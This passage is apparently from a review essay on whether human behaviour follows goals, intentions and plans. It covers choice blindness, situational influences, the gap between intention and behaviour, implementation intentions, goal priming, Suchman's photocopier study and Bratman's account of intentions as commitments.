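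People noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had never made, with about as much detail and confidence as when they explained real choices. Sometimes they mentioned features that only the wrong photograph had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

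Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness, and their group has found it in less artificial settings. When they secretly switched the jams and teas that 180 supermarket shoppers had just picked as their favorites, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In another study, 160 people filled in a survey about moral issues, and a trick page reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When they read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Anna Sagana and colleagues, working independently at Maastricht University, found that some eyewitnesses defended identifications they had not made.

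Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object to much of the evidence that people don't know their own reasons. They argue that researchers should ask about what actually guided the choice, promptly, and in a way that would pick up whatever people do know. In their view, the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far, which would favor the pair on the right. A shopper who said that the last pair felt slightly better may have given her actual reason, and she would have been correct to deny choosing it for its position.

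This objection is strong against Nisbett and Wilson, but it does not explain the man who cited the earrings, whose reason cannot have influenced his choice. He may have forgotten the first face, or trusted the experimenter to hand him the right photograph, and then described what he liked about the one he was holding. Even so, his answer shows that healthy people, like the patients with utilization behaviour, can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice.

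Choice blindness doesn't show that people had no reasons for their original choices. A participant might have picked a photograph for the woman's smile and known it at the time. It also doesn't show how often people invent reasons in daily life, where nobody secretly swaps what they chose. Someone who says she made an omelette because the spinach was about to go off may well be right.

Even an invented reason can be useful. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Fiery Cushman argues that habits, instincts and social norms contain a lot of information that people cannot reason with directly. Someone who has acted on a habit can ask what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Suppose the woman always takes the back road to work. When her sister asks why, she says the main road is slow before nine. She may never have had that thought before, but she probably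 formed the habit because the back road got her there faster. Inventing the reason turns the information in the habit into a belief she can check, use in planning another trip or pass on to her sister.

On this account, people may adopt a preference that has no basis when the action carried no information, as with a switched photograph. Johansson and Hall found some evidence of this in a later study. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the experimenters had led them to believe they had chosen it. Explaining a choice can therefore help create a preference, even when people seem to be describing one they already had.

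A goal that someone attaches to an action only after doing it becomes a goal in the full sense if they keep it and use it the next time they choose. This complicates the dispute about goals, in which critics can say that people often attach goals to their actions only afterward.

### One act under several descriptions

People can also describe what they are doing in several ways while they are doing it. A woman pouring coffee could say that she is tilting a pot, making a drink or waking herself up, and all three would be true. In *What do people think they're doing?* (1987), Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner set out a theory of which description a person will have in mind. They arrange descriptions in levels, from how a person does something at the lower levels to why, or with what effect, at the higher ones. People tend to move to a higher level when they can, and to drop to a lower one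 when the action becomes difficult.

In 1984, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues gave people coffee in either a normal cup or an awkward one that weighed about half a kilogram. Afterwards, people rated how well various descriptions fitted what they had done. Those with the heavy cup preferred descriptions such as "lifting a cup to my lips". Those with the normal cup were more inclined to describe it as getting energized or feeding a caffeine habit.

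On its own, this shows only that people's attention shifts. Someone concentrating on a heavy cup may still want to wake up. The next part of the experiment is more relevant to whether goals are nebulous. The researchers suggested to some people that drinking coffee was a way of seeking stimulation, and to others that it was a way of avoiding it. Everyone could then adjust the volume of some music. People who had used the heavy cup tended to turn it up or down in line with the suggestion they had heard. People who had used the normal cup already had their own idea of what they were doing, and the suggestion affected them less.

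We can therefore measure how vague a goal is by how easily a suggestion changes what the person thinks the action is for. A definite goal should be harder to change this way. By this measure, the same act can have a clear purpose for one person and hardly any for another, depending on a detail as trivial as the weight of a cup.

A low-level description can also be the more useful one. In 1989, Vallacher, Wegner and Maria Somoza told people that their audience would be either easy or hard to persuade, then had them read a speech aloud. Speakers who expected an easy audience stumbled less if they thought about persuading people, while those who expected a hard one stumbled less if they thought about their voice and delivery. Losing sight of a larger goal during a difficult task may therefore help someone achieve it. When the egg runs down the side of the stove, for example, the woman will probably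 do better thinking about the cloth than about breakfast.

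## How far situations, intentions and long-term goals predict behaviour

Someone can lose sight of a goal for a few minutes and still spend the month much as they intended. Whether goals matter over longer periods depends partly on what predicts behaviour. If people mostly act on the opportunities in front of them, changing their surroundings should change what they do, and what they said they wanted a month earlier should not predict it well.

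### Changing the situation

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports a well-known experiment on the power of situations. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. About half were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious officials have passed him by. The others were going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters had a man slump in a doorway along the route, where he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

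Before the students set off, an assistant told some that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. Of those told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late. Several students who were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

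These groups were very small, and the 10% was one student out of ten. Darley and Batson also reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, but 53% of the students assigned to talk about the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that results like these are poor grounds for concluding that the parable had no effect. The experiment is stronger evidence that hurry affects helping than that thinking about helping has no effect.

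Darley and Batson asked the students about the man afterwards. Some of those who had hurried past said they had seen him but had not worked out at the time that he might need help. They fit the critics' view of action well, since they never consulted their wish to help people in distress. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. They were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, so they had to let down either the experimenter or the man in the doorway. Darley and Batson explain their behaviour by "conflict, rather than callousness", and such a conflict requires at least two goals.

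In 1980, West Germany began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts then fell from about 153,000 a year to about 54,000 in 1986. People who stole a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so the police were now likely to stop them.

If these thieves had set out to get a vehicle and then looked for a way to do it, many of them should have switched to cars. But car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000 over the same period. Bicycle thefts went up for two years but were lower in 1986 than in 1980. Most of the motorcycle thefts that stopped therefore seem to have depended on an easy opportunity. Expected utility theory can easily account for this, because the fines made stealing a motorcycle less attractive and cars are harder to steal. The figures are stronger evidence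 against the idea that the thieves had a fixed goal and would find another way to reach it.

Smaller changes in the situation usually have smaller effects. A nudge changes how someone presents a choice, such as by simplifying a letter or adding a reminder, but leaves the options and prices much the same. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compares nudges in academic papers with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two organizations that test nudges for American government bodies. The nudges increased the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the government trials.

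DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals are more likely to publish a trial that worked, and a small trial has to produce a large effect to look convincing. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. Published experiments cited to show that situations control behaviour probably overstate their effects to a similar degree.

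### What stays the same about a person

People in the same situation don't all behave the same way, so behaviour depends on more than the situation. But individuals are less consistent across situations than their friends tend to think. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren various opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was honest in one situation was not much more likely than others to be honest in the next.

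Walter Mischel reviewed this and similar work in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that the correlation between what people do in one situation and what they do in another rarely exceeds about 0.3. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Many psychologists took his conclusion as an attack on the idea of personality.

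A low correlation between single acts is compatible with very stable averages, however. If every pair of acts has the correlation r, then the correlation between a person's average over n acts and their average over another n acts is

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If two single acts correlate at r = 0.3, averages over 5 acts correlate at 0.68, and averages over 20 acts at 0.90. A woman's average cheerfulness over 20 breakfasts therefore predicts her average over the next 20 much better than her cheerfulness at Monday's breakfast predicts her cheerfulness at Tuesday's.

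In a 2001 study, William Fleeson had students report several times a day on their recent behaviour, such as how talkative or hard-working they had been. A typical student varied about as much from hour to hour as students differed from one another. Nearly everyone was quiet at some times and talkative at others. Yet each student's average was highly stable from one part of the study to the next.

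Some of the variation also follows a pattern. Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright watched children at a summer camp for six weeks and recorded how each responded to particular events, such as teasing by a peer or a warning from an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, even though one lashed out when adults gave warnings and the other when children approached in a friendly way. Many children kept much the same pattern of responses throughout the summer. Mischel and Shoda describe these patterns with statements of the form "if this happens, the child does that", and treat them as part of the child's personality.

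Critics of goals could accept this kind of stability, since a stable profile looks a lot like a policy. But Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles partly by goals, which they think a situation activates along with expectations and feelings. We cannot tell which explanation is right from records of what the children did. A boy who shouts at every adult who warns him may do so because he wants to be left alone or because he has learned to shout.

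Philosophers have used the same experiments to argue about virtue. Gilbert Harman suggested in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense, and that people explain behaviour by character because they overlook the situation. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), made the more moderate claim that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but rarely broad ones such as honesty. Critics such as Rachana Kamtekar replied that a person with Aristotle's virtues has good reasons for acting differently in different situations, and that most people are not virtuous in this demanding sense. The reply seems right about Aristotle, but it leaves his defenders with less to say about ordinary people, whose behaviour Harman and Doris were trying to explain.

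### How often people do what they intend

Character is only an indirect guide to what someone will do. Researchers can also ask people what they intend and later check whether they did it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an analysis of 422 such studies in which the average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53. Prestwich (2015) expresses the same result, from 82,107 people, as intentions accounting for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). A more recent review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), puts the average at 0.42 across 465 studies.

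These correlations are high by the standards of psychology, but correlations this high can occur even when many people don't do what they intend. Suppose 100 people say whether they intend to go swimming next week (the numbers are invented). Sixty say yes, and 30 of them go. Forty say no, and 4 of them go anyway. The correlation between intending and going is 0.41, although half the people who intended to swim did not.

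Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions. The mismatch comes mainly from people who don't do what they intended, and much less from people who do things they hadn't intended. If people act on opportunities regardless of their intentions, they should often do things they never meant to do. These studies test that prediction poorly, because researchers in this field choose behaviours such as exercise and cancer screening, which hardly anyone does by accident. They don't ask people whether they intend to do things like open the fridge. Sheeran and Webb, who have spent much of their careers studying intentions, accept that most behaviour is habitual or triggered automatically by cues.

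Past behaviour also inflates the correlation between intention and behaviour. Someone who swims every Tuesday will probably say she intends to swim and then do so, even if she goes out of habit. Conner and Norman report that the average correlation falls to 0.22 when researchers take past behaviour into account. That adjustment may be too large, because the swimmer's past visits to the pool could themselves have come from a long-held intention.

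Intentions predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among the others. Intentions predict behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because they need more time, money or effort to reach the same goal.

Sheeran and his colleagues found that experience with a behaviour first strengthens the link between intention and behaviour, because it makes intentions more stable, and later weakens it, as habit takes over. If a woman has swum five times, knowing whether she intends to swim again helps predict whether she will, but once she has swum every Tuesday for ten years, the day of the week may be enough to predict it.

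These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change some people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes. They report the result as d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically differ from the average. If people swim for an hour a week on average, with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, then a d of 0.36 is an extra 18 minutes. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

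Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. Two later reviews of health behaviour differ on how much behaviour changes when intentions do. McDermott (2016) found a change of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour across 25 experiments on exercise and diet. Ryan Rhodes and Lisa Dickau looked only at exercise and found a change of 0.45 in intentions but only 0.15 in behaviour, which they called "trivial".

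Even the figure of 0.36 probably overstates the effect of changing intentions. Conner and Norman mention 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. So the 47 successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these 15 did, and behaviour by only 0.16 more. The comparison is crude, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that some of the treatments worked through something else, such as confidence. However, experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (r = 0.57), as we would expect if intentions have some influence.

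People mostly fail to act on their intentions because they forget, miss the moment, or find something more attractive to do. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy people forgot to do something after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they also had to attend to something else. Other people never prepare. For example, a man who firmly intends to use a condom may not have bought any. In most of these cases, the person still has the goal but doesn't consult it when it would make a difference.

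### Plans that hand control to a cue

In the 1990s, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy for this, known as an implementation intention. Someone with a goal such as posting a letter decides in advance on a cue and a response: "If I see the postbox by the station, then I will post the letter." In *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, Gollwitzer and Oettingen write that people who make such plans delegate control of their behaviour to the cue.

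Some researchers think an if-then plan works in two steps. First, thinking about the cue in advance makes it easier to notice. In one experiment, people listened to a story read quickly and had to pick out five-letter words. Everyone knew that "Laura" and "mouse" would be common, but some had also planned to press L on hearing "Laura" and M on hearing "mouse". People with this plan responded better to those two words than people without it, but worse to other five-letter words.

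Second, the plan links the cue to the response, so the person can start without deciding again. People who planned to press a button especially fast when they saw the number 3 did so even while busy with a difficult second task. In other experiments, people with such plans responded faster after the cue had appeared too briefly to notice.

Planning when and where to act does not seem to work by making people want the outcome more. In a hospital study, people withdrawing from opiates had to write a short CV by the end of the day. Half planned when and where they would start writing it, and the other half planned when and where they would eat lunch. In the first group 80% wrote the CV, while nobody in the second group did, although the two groups had reported equal commitment to the task.

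If-then plans don't fit neatly with either side of the dispute about goals. A woman might decide at breakfast to post a letter to her sister when she passes the postbox. When she sees the postbox, she responds to it much as she would out of habit, and she need not think about why the letter matters. But she made the plan because she had a goal, and the plan seems to remain dependent on that goal in a way that a habit does not. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer reported in 2005 that if-then plans helped people only if they held the underlying goal strongly or if something had recently activated it. If her sister phones to say that she no longer needs the letter, the sight of the postbox should lose its effect, whereas a habit of stopping there might continue for weeks.

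In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that these plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analyzed 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was behaviour, thoughts or feelings. Effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people rehearsed it and when they were highly motivated.

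Behaviour is at the bottom of that range, with an average effect of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for all outcomes together, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. Selective publication may have inflated both figures. One correction method, which fills in unsuccessful studies that seem to be missing, barely changes the overall average (0.35). Another, which combines several models of how studies get published, reduces it to 0.15. The first method is known for correcting too little, so the true average is probably closer to 0.15, though still above zero.

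Results from medical trials are similar. Crawshaw's *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, a review of 266 trials, reports effects between 0.19 and 0.37 on self-reported behaviour. Objective measures gave similar results but came from fewer trials. An earlier analysis by Justin Presseau and colleagues, summarized in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, found a wider gap. Effects on health behaviour ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 in self-reports and from 0.14 to 0.37 in objective measures. Self-reports may show larger effects because people who have just written a plan to exercise are reluctant to admit that they didn't follow it.

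Large field trials have had mixed results. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Among the 287,228 people in the study, turnout was 43.8% for those assigned to the planning calls and 42.9% for those who received no call, an effect size (d) of about 0.02. According to the Behavioral Scientist, callers did not reach many of the voters, and the estimated effect on those they did reach was 4.1 percentage points.

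A preregistered trial at an American gym found no benefit from planning workouts. The researchers asked half of 877 members to choose the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and offered to send them calendar invitations. The other half recalled when they had exercised over the previous two weeks. Those who planned went to the gym 2.3 times on average, and the others went 2.6 times. Planners were more than twice as likely to go on a day they had chosen as on another day, so the plans predicted when people would go without making them go more often. Without the comparison group, the researchers might well have concluded that planning worked.

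Voting happens on one day, but a gym is open all week, so a plan to go on Tuesday may just replace a visit on Wednesday, and seeing the gym is a weaker cue if tomorrow will do equally well. Katherine Milkman and colleagues similarly found that prompting employees to plan their flu vaccinations helped where the clinic was open for a single day but not where people had several days to choose from.

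People also have to want to use the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers prompted people to make if-then plans for keeping their distance from others. *If-then planning, self-control, and boredom as predictors of adherence* reports no effect on the group as a whole. Adherence held up better among people who meant to use their plans, but about a quarter of participants had little intention of doing so. Tying an action to a cue seems to help people who already have a goal and one good opportunity to act on it, but it does much less to create the goal.

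### Life goals and conflicts between them

Most experiments on intentions last weeks, but Olivia Atherton and colleagues followed 251 people from the start of college, at about 18, to the age of 40. Participants periodically rated the importance of life goals such as money, family, religion, politics and pleasure. In a 2021 paper, they described these goals as moderately to highly stable. People who cared more about money than their classmates did at 18 still tended to care more about it two decades later, although the group's average ratings of their goals' importance fell with age.

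This is strong evidence against the idea that all human goals are transient. It does not show how the goals affected behaviour, because a person can rate wealth as important every few years and do little about it. Conner and Norman describe a study of healthy eating that did measure behaviour. People's intentions predicted how their diets had changed six years later (r = 0.29, after accounting for earlier eating), and did so more strongly if the intention had stayed the same over the first six months. Few of them can have been thinking about their questionnaire answers when they shopped for food. They may have consulted the goal now and then, or used it once to change what they kept in the kitchen and then eaten whatever was there.

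Stable goals can still conflict. In 1988, Robert Emmons and Laura King asked students to list their personal strivings, the things they were typically trying to do, and to judge whether success in each one would help or harm the others. Someone might, for example, be trying both to save money and to be generous to friends. Students with more conflict reported more distress and more physical complaints. When Emmons and King then sampled students' thoughts and activities during the day, students spent more time thinking about conflicting strivings and less time acting on them. Both samples had fewer than 50 students.

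Someone who knew how much of her savings she would give up to be more generous could settle on a compromise, perhaps a modest present, and buy it. The students who thought more and did less seem to have had trouble working out this trade-off, like the students who could not say how much more a long shot had to pay to be worth taking. That may be one reason why it helps to commit to a decision and stop reconsidering it.

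Intentions also predict behaviour less well when they conflict with other goals. Conner and Norman cite a review of exercise studies in which competing goals weakened the link between intention and behaviour in six of nine tests. Sheeran and Webb add that people sometimes find an excuse to pursue the competing goal. For example, a man who intends to work on a paper but wants a break may decide that he has earned one.

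### Goals that work unnoticed

Defenders of goal-based explanations say that people who show no sign of consulting a goal are following one unconsciously. In 2001, John Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues reported several experiments that seemed to show that this was possible. People solved a word puzzle that contained either neutral words or words about achievement, such as "win" and "strive". Those who had seen the achievement words found more words in later puzzles, apparently without realizing that the first puzzle had affected them. Psychologists call this effect goal priming.

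Other researchers have struggled to repeat such results. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to replicate the effect of achievement words. A year earlier, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues had repeated a related experiment by Bargh, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. When Doyen's team timed the walk with infrared sensors, the words made no difference. In a second experiment, people did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to.

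Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of word primes in 2016 and found an average effect on behaviour of about d = 0.35, which was larger when people valued the primed goal. Given what happened to the estimates for nudges and if-then plans, an average of published studies is not very reassuring. The 13 field studies of goal priming at work had only 683 participants in total, and their results suggest publication bias.

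The doubts mostly concern large effects on complicated behaviour some time after the prime. There is much stronger evidence that briefly seeing one word can speed up someone's response to a related word, so these failures do not overturn the finding that frequent runners recognized "jogging" faster after briefly seeing the word for the place where they usually ran.

The failures also do not show that goals never influence people unnoticed. Someone who intends to buy milk may notice a shop sign before she has thought of milk. But a defender who says that an unconscious goal was guiding the woman at the stove needs evidence about that particular goal. The critics, too, can no longer rely on the slow walkers, once a favourite example of how a trivial feature of a situation can control what people do.

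## What plans do for people who have them

Many intentions come with a plan for carrying them out. In the early 1980s, Xerox built a photocopier help system on the idea that such a plan works like a program, which is close to Miller, Galanter and Pribram's view. Suchman, who worked at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people trying to use the system.

### Stuck at the photocopier

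Customers had complained that one of Xerox's large copiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices and ended up as confused as they were, so she decided she needed video. By the time of her main study, the copier had a computer that displayed instructions on a screen. She filmed people who had never used it, some of them in pairs. To work together, the pairs had to tell each other what they thought was going on, which let Suchman hear their reasoning.

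She wrote up the sessions in four columns: what users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what it displayed in response, and the designers' reason for that response.

Users began by answering questions on the screen about their originals and the copies they wanted. The program matched the answers to a plan for the job, and the designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out that plan. Whenever a user changed the state of the copier, for example by closing a lid, the program checked whether the copier was ready for the last step of the plan. If not, it worked back to the step that would supply what was missing and displayed that step's instruction. This often worked well. When one pair repeated a job with their original still on the glass, the program skipped the instructions for putting it there.

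It failed in several sessions when people tried to copy a bound document:

1. They lifted a large hinged part called the Bound Document Aid and put the document on the glass underneath.
2. The screen told them to slide the "document cover" over it. This was a smaller part inside the Aid, but they took the Aid itself to be the cover and shut it.
3. A sensor registered that the Aid was closed. The plan required it to be open at this stage, so the program returned to the instruction for lifting it.
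4. The users saw the display change and assumed that they had done the right thing. One was a little doubtful, having "just banged it down" instead of sliding anything.
5. They then read the instruction and found that they had already followed it.

People in conversation usually treat a new instruction as a sign that they did the last thing correctly, and a repeated one as a request to do it again or better. Neither interpretation was right here. One user concluded that the copier was supposed to continue by itself, and later that the document must be in the wrong place. Another pair went back to the opening questions. A third lifted the Aid again, looked more carefully and found the cover. Several said aloud that they had already done what the screen told them to do, but the copier could not detect speech.

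In another session, a user with a three-page document loaded only the first page, made four copies of it, and then replaced it with the second, thinking she was moving on to the next page. The sensors detected only that there was still an original in the tray, so the screen kept displaying the instruction to remove it. The designers had allowed for only one of the two plans that her action fitted.

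Suchman concluded that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She thinks people use a plan as one resource, along with whatever they can see and hear at the time. On her account, plans are vague for a good reason, since people can't foresee the details of the situations in which they will use them.

Suchman questions the role of plans, not goals. She opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between European navigators, who chart a course and try to stay on it, and navigators from Truk in Micronesia, who steer by the wind, waves and stars as they find them. The Trukese navigator cannot describe his course in advance, but he can point to his destination at any moment. Suchman holds that all action is really like the Trukese navigator's.

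A few filmed sessions can refute a general claim, such as the idea that designers can tell what someone is doing from a plan and some sensor readings. The video also shows why the inference failed, which a count of errors would not. But Suchman chose first-time users and tasks that she knew caused trouble, so her sessions cannot show how often people depart from plans. They also don't show that the users had no plan in mind. Those who shut the Aid may have had a clear plan but been wrong about which part was the cover.

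### Arithmetic in shops and kitchens

Schools teach arithmetic as a set of procedures that people can use anywhere. The anthropologist Jean Lave and her colleagues studied whether adults do so. *Arithmetic Procedures In Everyday Situations* (Lave, 1982) describes how Michael Murtaugh followed 25 experienced shoppers around supermarkets in Orange County, California. A partial analysis covered 450 items bought by 13 of them. The shoppers chose 265 items without difficulty, had some problem with the other 185, and did arithmetic for only 79. By the time they started calculating, they had usually narrowed the choice to two products.

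Lave thinks that shoppers often did these sums to justify a choice. One woman put two pounds of noodles costing $1.12 in her cart, remarked that they were cheaper than another brand, and only then began to compare prices. The other brand cost $1.98 for four pounds. She rounded the prices to $1 and $2, which made the price per pound equal, and then went back to the exact figures to look for a difference. The other brand was cheaper, at 49.5 cents a pound compared with 56. She had also said that the four-pound bag might take her six months to finish, which was a good reason not to buy it.

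When people did calculate, they were remarkably accurate. Lave (1985), in the *Introduction* to a set of articles on everyday problem-solving, compares the shoppers with two groups that other researchers had studied:

| Group | Correct in daily life | Correct on a school-like test |
|---|---|---|
| Californian shoppers (sums for 65 purchases) | 98% | 59% |
| Brazilian market sellers | 99% | 74% |
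| Warehouse workers at a Baltimore dairy | no errors observed | 64% |

The researchers designed the tests to include problems like those people had already solved in daily life. Shoppers' years of schooling predicted their test scores but not how often they did arithmetic in the supermarket.

The shoppers made mistakes but tended to catch them. One woman said that three pounds of spaghetti for $1.79 saved nothing compared with one pound for 59 cents, then noticed that the small packet held only 12 ounces and corrected herself. Lave argues that people can check their work better when the problem, the answer and the goods are all in front of them.

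However, this comparison overstates the shoppers' ability at arithmetic, because they could choose which sums to attempt, give up on hard ones, and often needed to know only which product was cheaper. When psychologists in the 1970s asked women in a supermarket which of two sizes was the better buy, only 32% could work it out by comparing proportions, even though the sizes were in a simple ratio of 2 to 3. Being in a shop is evidently not enough to make people good at such sums. It may matter more that they are solving a problem they have set themselves.

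Lave's colleague Olivia de la Rocha studied a small group of people who had just joined a diet program and had to measure their food. In the best-known case, a dieter needed three-quarters of the two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese that the program allowed. The method taught at school would be to calculate 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 cup. The dieter measured out two-thirds of a cup, tipped it onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut a cross in it and removed one quarter.

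The dieter worked out a method from the things at hand, but used an exact goal from a plan to decide how much cheese to leave. The case therefore supports Suchman's view of plans and counts against the idea that human goals are always nebulous. Other parts of the program were harder to keep up. Lave reports that dieters soon found its careful measuring hard to combine with cooking for a family.

### Directions to the subway

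*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguishes two views of plan use. In the first, a plan is a program, and a simple mechanism carries out each step as written and stops when something goes wrong. The second treats a plan as a communication, whose user has to work out what each step means in the situation at hand, like someone following a friend's advice.

In their example, three people who did not know the area found their way three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station using a single sentence of directions. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right.

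A machine that followed those directions literally would not have got far. Essex Street had no sign at that corner, which bothered the walkers, but they crossed it anyway. They knew which hill "the hill" meant only because they could see just one. To reach it, they had to detour briefly to the right around a fence, which the directions did not mention. They also had to realize that the entrance to a parking lot did not count as the first right.

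Agre and Chapman argue that nobody could write all this down in advance. A programmer would have to foresee everything that might change and explain how to recognize each object. Chapman had also proved that the computation needed to construct such plans grows unmanageable as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. A programmer can save effort by using ready-made subplans, such as one for crossing a road, but each subplan then has to work in all circumstances, which makes it very hard to write.

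A program may also miss opportunities. Agre and Chapman imagine someone going to another room for a pen who passes one on a desk along the way. Someone who only followed a plan to fetch the pen from the other room would walk past it. The person in the example notices the pen and picks it up, but it is useful to them only because they want a pen, so taking this opportunity is also acting on a goal.

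They suspect that people use their own plans much as they use directions from others. That seems right for a shopping list, which leaves out how to find anything in the shop. It is less obvious for a plan someone made a minute ago and still remembers the reasons for, and the example of three people walking to a station is not enough evidence to settle the question.

### Intentions as commitments

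Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives the most influential explanation of why people make plans even though they have to work out so much later. AI researchers used the book as a basis for software. Bratman argues that intentions, unlike desires, are commitments. A woman can want to have lunch with her sister on Friday and also want to work through lunch that day, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both.

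Suppose that on Monday she decides on the lunch. According to Bratman, the intention then has several effects:

- It settles the question. She stops weighing lunch against work unless something important changes.
- It raises further questions, such as how to get into town, which she has to answer in time.
- It filters her options. When a colleague suggests a meeting at one o'clock on Friday, she turns it down without comparing its merits with those of the lunch.
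- It lets people coordinate. Her sister can book a table, and she herself can arrange to do her errands in town on the same trip.

Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate, often least when they have to act, and because they need to know what others and their own future selves will do. Someone who reconsidered everything at each moment would be slow to act and impossible to make arrangements with. Bratman also insists that plans are partial. On Monday the woman need not have chosen a restaurant, let alone a dish, and choosing then would waste effort. Most such plans are looser than if-then plans.

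One objection is that commitment seems to create new reasons to act, which would let anyone make a foolish idea sensible by deciding to act on it. Bratman replies that an intention affects which options a person considers at all, rather than adding a reason for one of them, and that a plan that was foolish from the start remains open to criticism.

It is harder to say when people should reconsider. If the woman had to deliberate about whether to reconsider every time something changed, her commitment would save her no effort. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider, which are reasonable if they work well in the long run. So even his account, the strongest rival to the critics' view, relies on something like a habit to keep intentions in place.

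### Why people stick to their goals

Bratman is mainly concerned with what intentions do and what makes them rational. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people do commit themselves in this way. In many experiments, people stay with a chosen goal longer than would earn them the most reward. Reluctance to waste the money or effort they have already put in cannot fully explain this. In one study, adults and children tended to stick with a goal when they learned its costs only after choosing it, even though they had not yet put in either.

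In an experiment by Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a goal in small steps while its value and that of the alternatives kept changing. As they got closer to the goal, they took less and less notice of the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. Those who persisted most were also worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This looks a lot like Bratman's filter. The result also means people's goals influence which opportunities they notice.

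Holton and colleagues suggest that such stubbornness saves effort. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can spend the day working out how to get the ingredients instead of comparing recipes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking through other recipes would take 1 unit of effort and give her a 10% chance of finding a dinner worth 5 units more. The expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, less than the effort, so she should stick with lasagne. An experimenter who counted only the value of her dinners would call her too stubborn.

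Persistence can also protect a goal from temptation. In the morning, someone may prefer a home-cooked dinner to expensive take-out, but reverse that preference when she walks past the restaurant in the evening. If she has stopped looking for alternatives, she may not notice the restaurant. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a personal goal, such as studying, made them slower to recognize a word for a temptation, such as "basketball". Given the record of goal priming, that result needs more support than a single study. Holton and colleagues also suggest that a goal can supply its own motivation. For example, football players may join a game to get exercise, but once it starts they mostly want to win.

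These explanations give reasons why persistence could be useful, but they don't show that it evolved or developed for those reasons. If it did, people should persist more when reconsidering takes a lot of effort or temptation is likely. Holton and colleagues list whether people adjust their commitment this way as an open question.

In one task with several stages, people tended to choose goals that had been rewarded before, as a model-free learner would, and then planned flexibly how to reach them. A person can therefore pick a goal largely out of habit and still consult it at every step.

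### Where the accounts disagree

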